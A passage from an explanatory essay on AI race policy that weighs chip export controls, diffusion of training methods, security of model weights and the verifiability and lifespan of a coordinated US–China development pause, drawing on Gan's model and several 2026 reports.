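Access to chips doesn't seem to fully determine who leads. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which are short of chips but trail the leading models by only months. Something must make up for the shortage, whether borrowed methods, compute from abroad or better use of the chips they have.

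Gan's model shows why borrowed methods could make the controls less effective. It starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The model fits those figures only if the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Halving the follower's compute would then slow it by only about 5% at first, whereas halving diffusion would slow it by about 41%. The 81% is derived from the judgement about catch-up time, not measured, so these results can't establish how much borrowed methods would weaken the controls. Compute also becomes more important as the follower gets closer and has less to copy. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would catch a stopped leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

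Chip controls also change what the target country does. Epoch AI reports that tighter limits on Nvidia's H20 chip led to a pause in its official sales to China, and that Huawei became the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Smugglers supplied some of the rest. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China this way in 2024, but doubts that smuggling could supply the millions needed to close most of the gap with the big American companies.

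Someone who holds the new-ability view should expect export controls to have less effect, because a group with few chips might still find the decisive method. A chip shortage may even encourage its researchers to look for methods that need less compute. Controls would still limit how many copies of the resulting system the group could run, so they might matter more after the discovery than before it.

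### Model security

A follower that stole the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would bring its AI researchers up to the leader's level in a day. If the leader is working at ten times the old pace, that theft is worth forty units of progress. The follower would still need chips to run the stolen model, and if it had less compute than the leader, it would begin to fall behind again unless it stole more weights. Security and export controls therefore support each other on the multiplier view.

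On the new-ability view, guarding the weights may not be enough to keep a lead. A training method might fit on a page, and an employee could remember it after moving to another company. To protect it, the leader would have to tell fewer people and restrict who sees experimental results, which would slow its own research. It would still need to protect the weights, because a thief who couldn't reconstruct the method might get the model to do so.

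Good security improves safety on either account, since a company with a safe lead can use part of it for testing. But extreme secrecy leaves a small group in control of the most capable systems and makes their work harder for outsiders to check. Chan and colleagues point out that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. A government could reduce this conflict by protecting weights and methods while giving independent evaluators access to both.

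### A coordinated slowdown

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September 2026 call for the industry to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Opponents of a slowdown usually worry that a less careful rival would take the lead. Gan's model partly supports this worry when only one side slows down. In one calibration, limiting the leader's monthly risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world, because a racing follower catches up just as both reach dangerous capabilities.

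Supporters answer that racing is a poor way to avoid that outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that at most one party could win, that the winner might not be the United States, and that humanity could lose control of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that the assumptions people use to justify the race imply that it is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other state, those states have a strong reason to stop the leader before it finishes.

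If both sides pause, each needs time to respond if the other cheats. Gan calculates how that time shrinks as compute keeps growing. At the start of a pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Two years later, it would have more chips and would need only 5.7 months. In Gan's example, an agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs when the response time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

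| Terms of the pause | How long both sides have reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

All of these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would stop development at the level of top human experts in 2035. Gan's dates depend on assumed national interests and costs, so the direction of the result is more useful than the exact number of months. Growth in compute limits how long an agreement lasts, so one that also limited new chips should last longer.

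A pause is easier to verify on the multiplier view, where a dangerous advance takes a lot of compute, because inspectors can count chips and audit large data centres. If a small group could find a decisive method with a few thousand chips, inspectors would have to monitor the research itself. Plan A would make research transparent during the pause, but a state is more likely to accept inspectors in its data centres than in every laboratory.

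The new-ability view might still make leaders more willing to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The appeal of racing depends partly on how much the winner gains and how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be. A frontrunner confident of winning may prefer to race if both countries know what it takes to build superintelligence, but neither can be sure of winning if they don't. That uncertainty also gives the weaker country a chance it wouldn't have if compute decided the race, and that country may be the harder one to persuade to stop.
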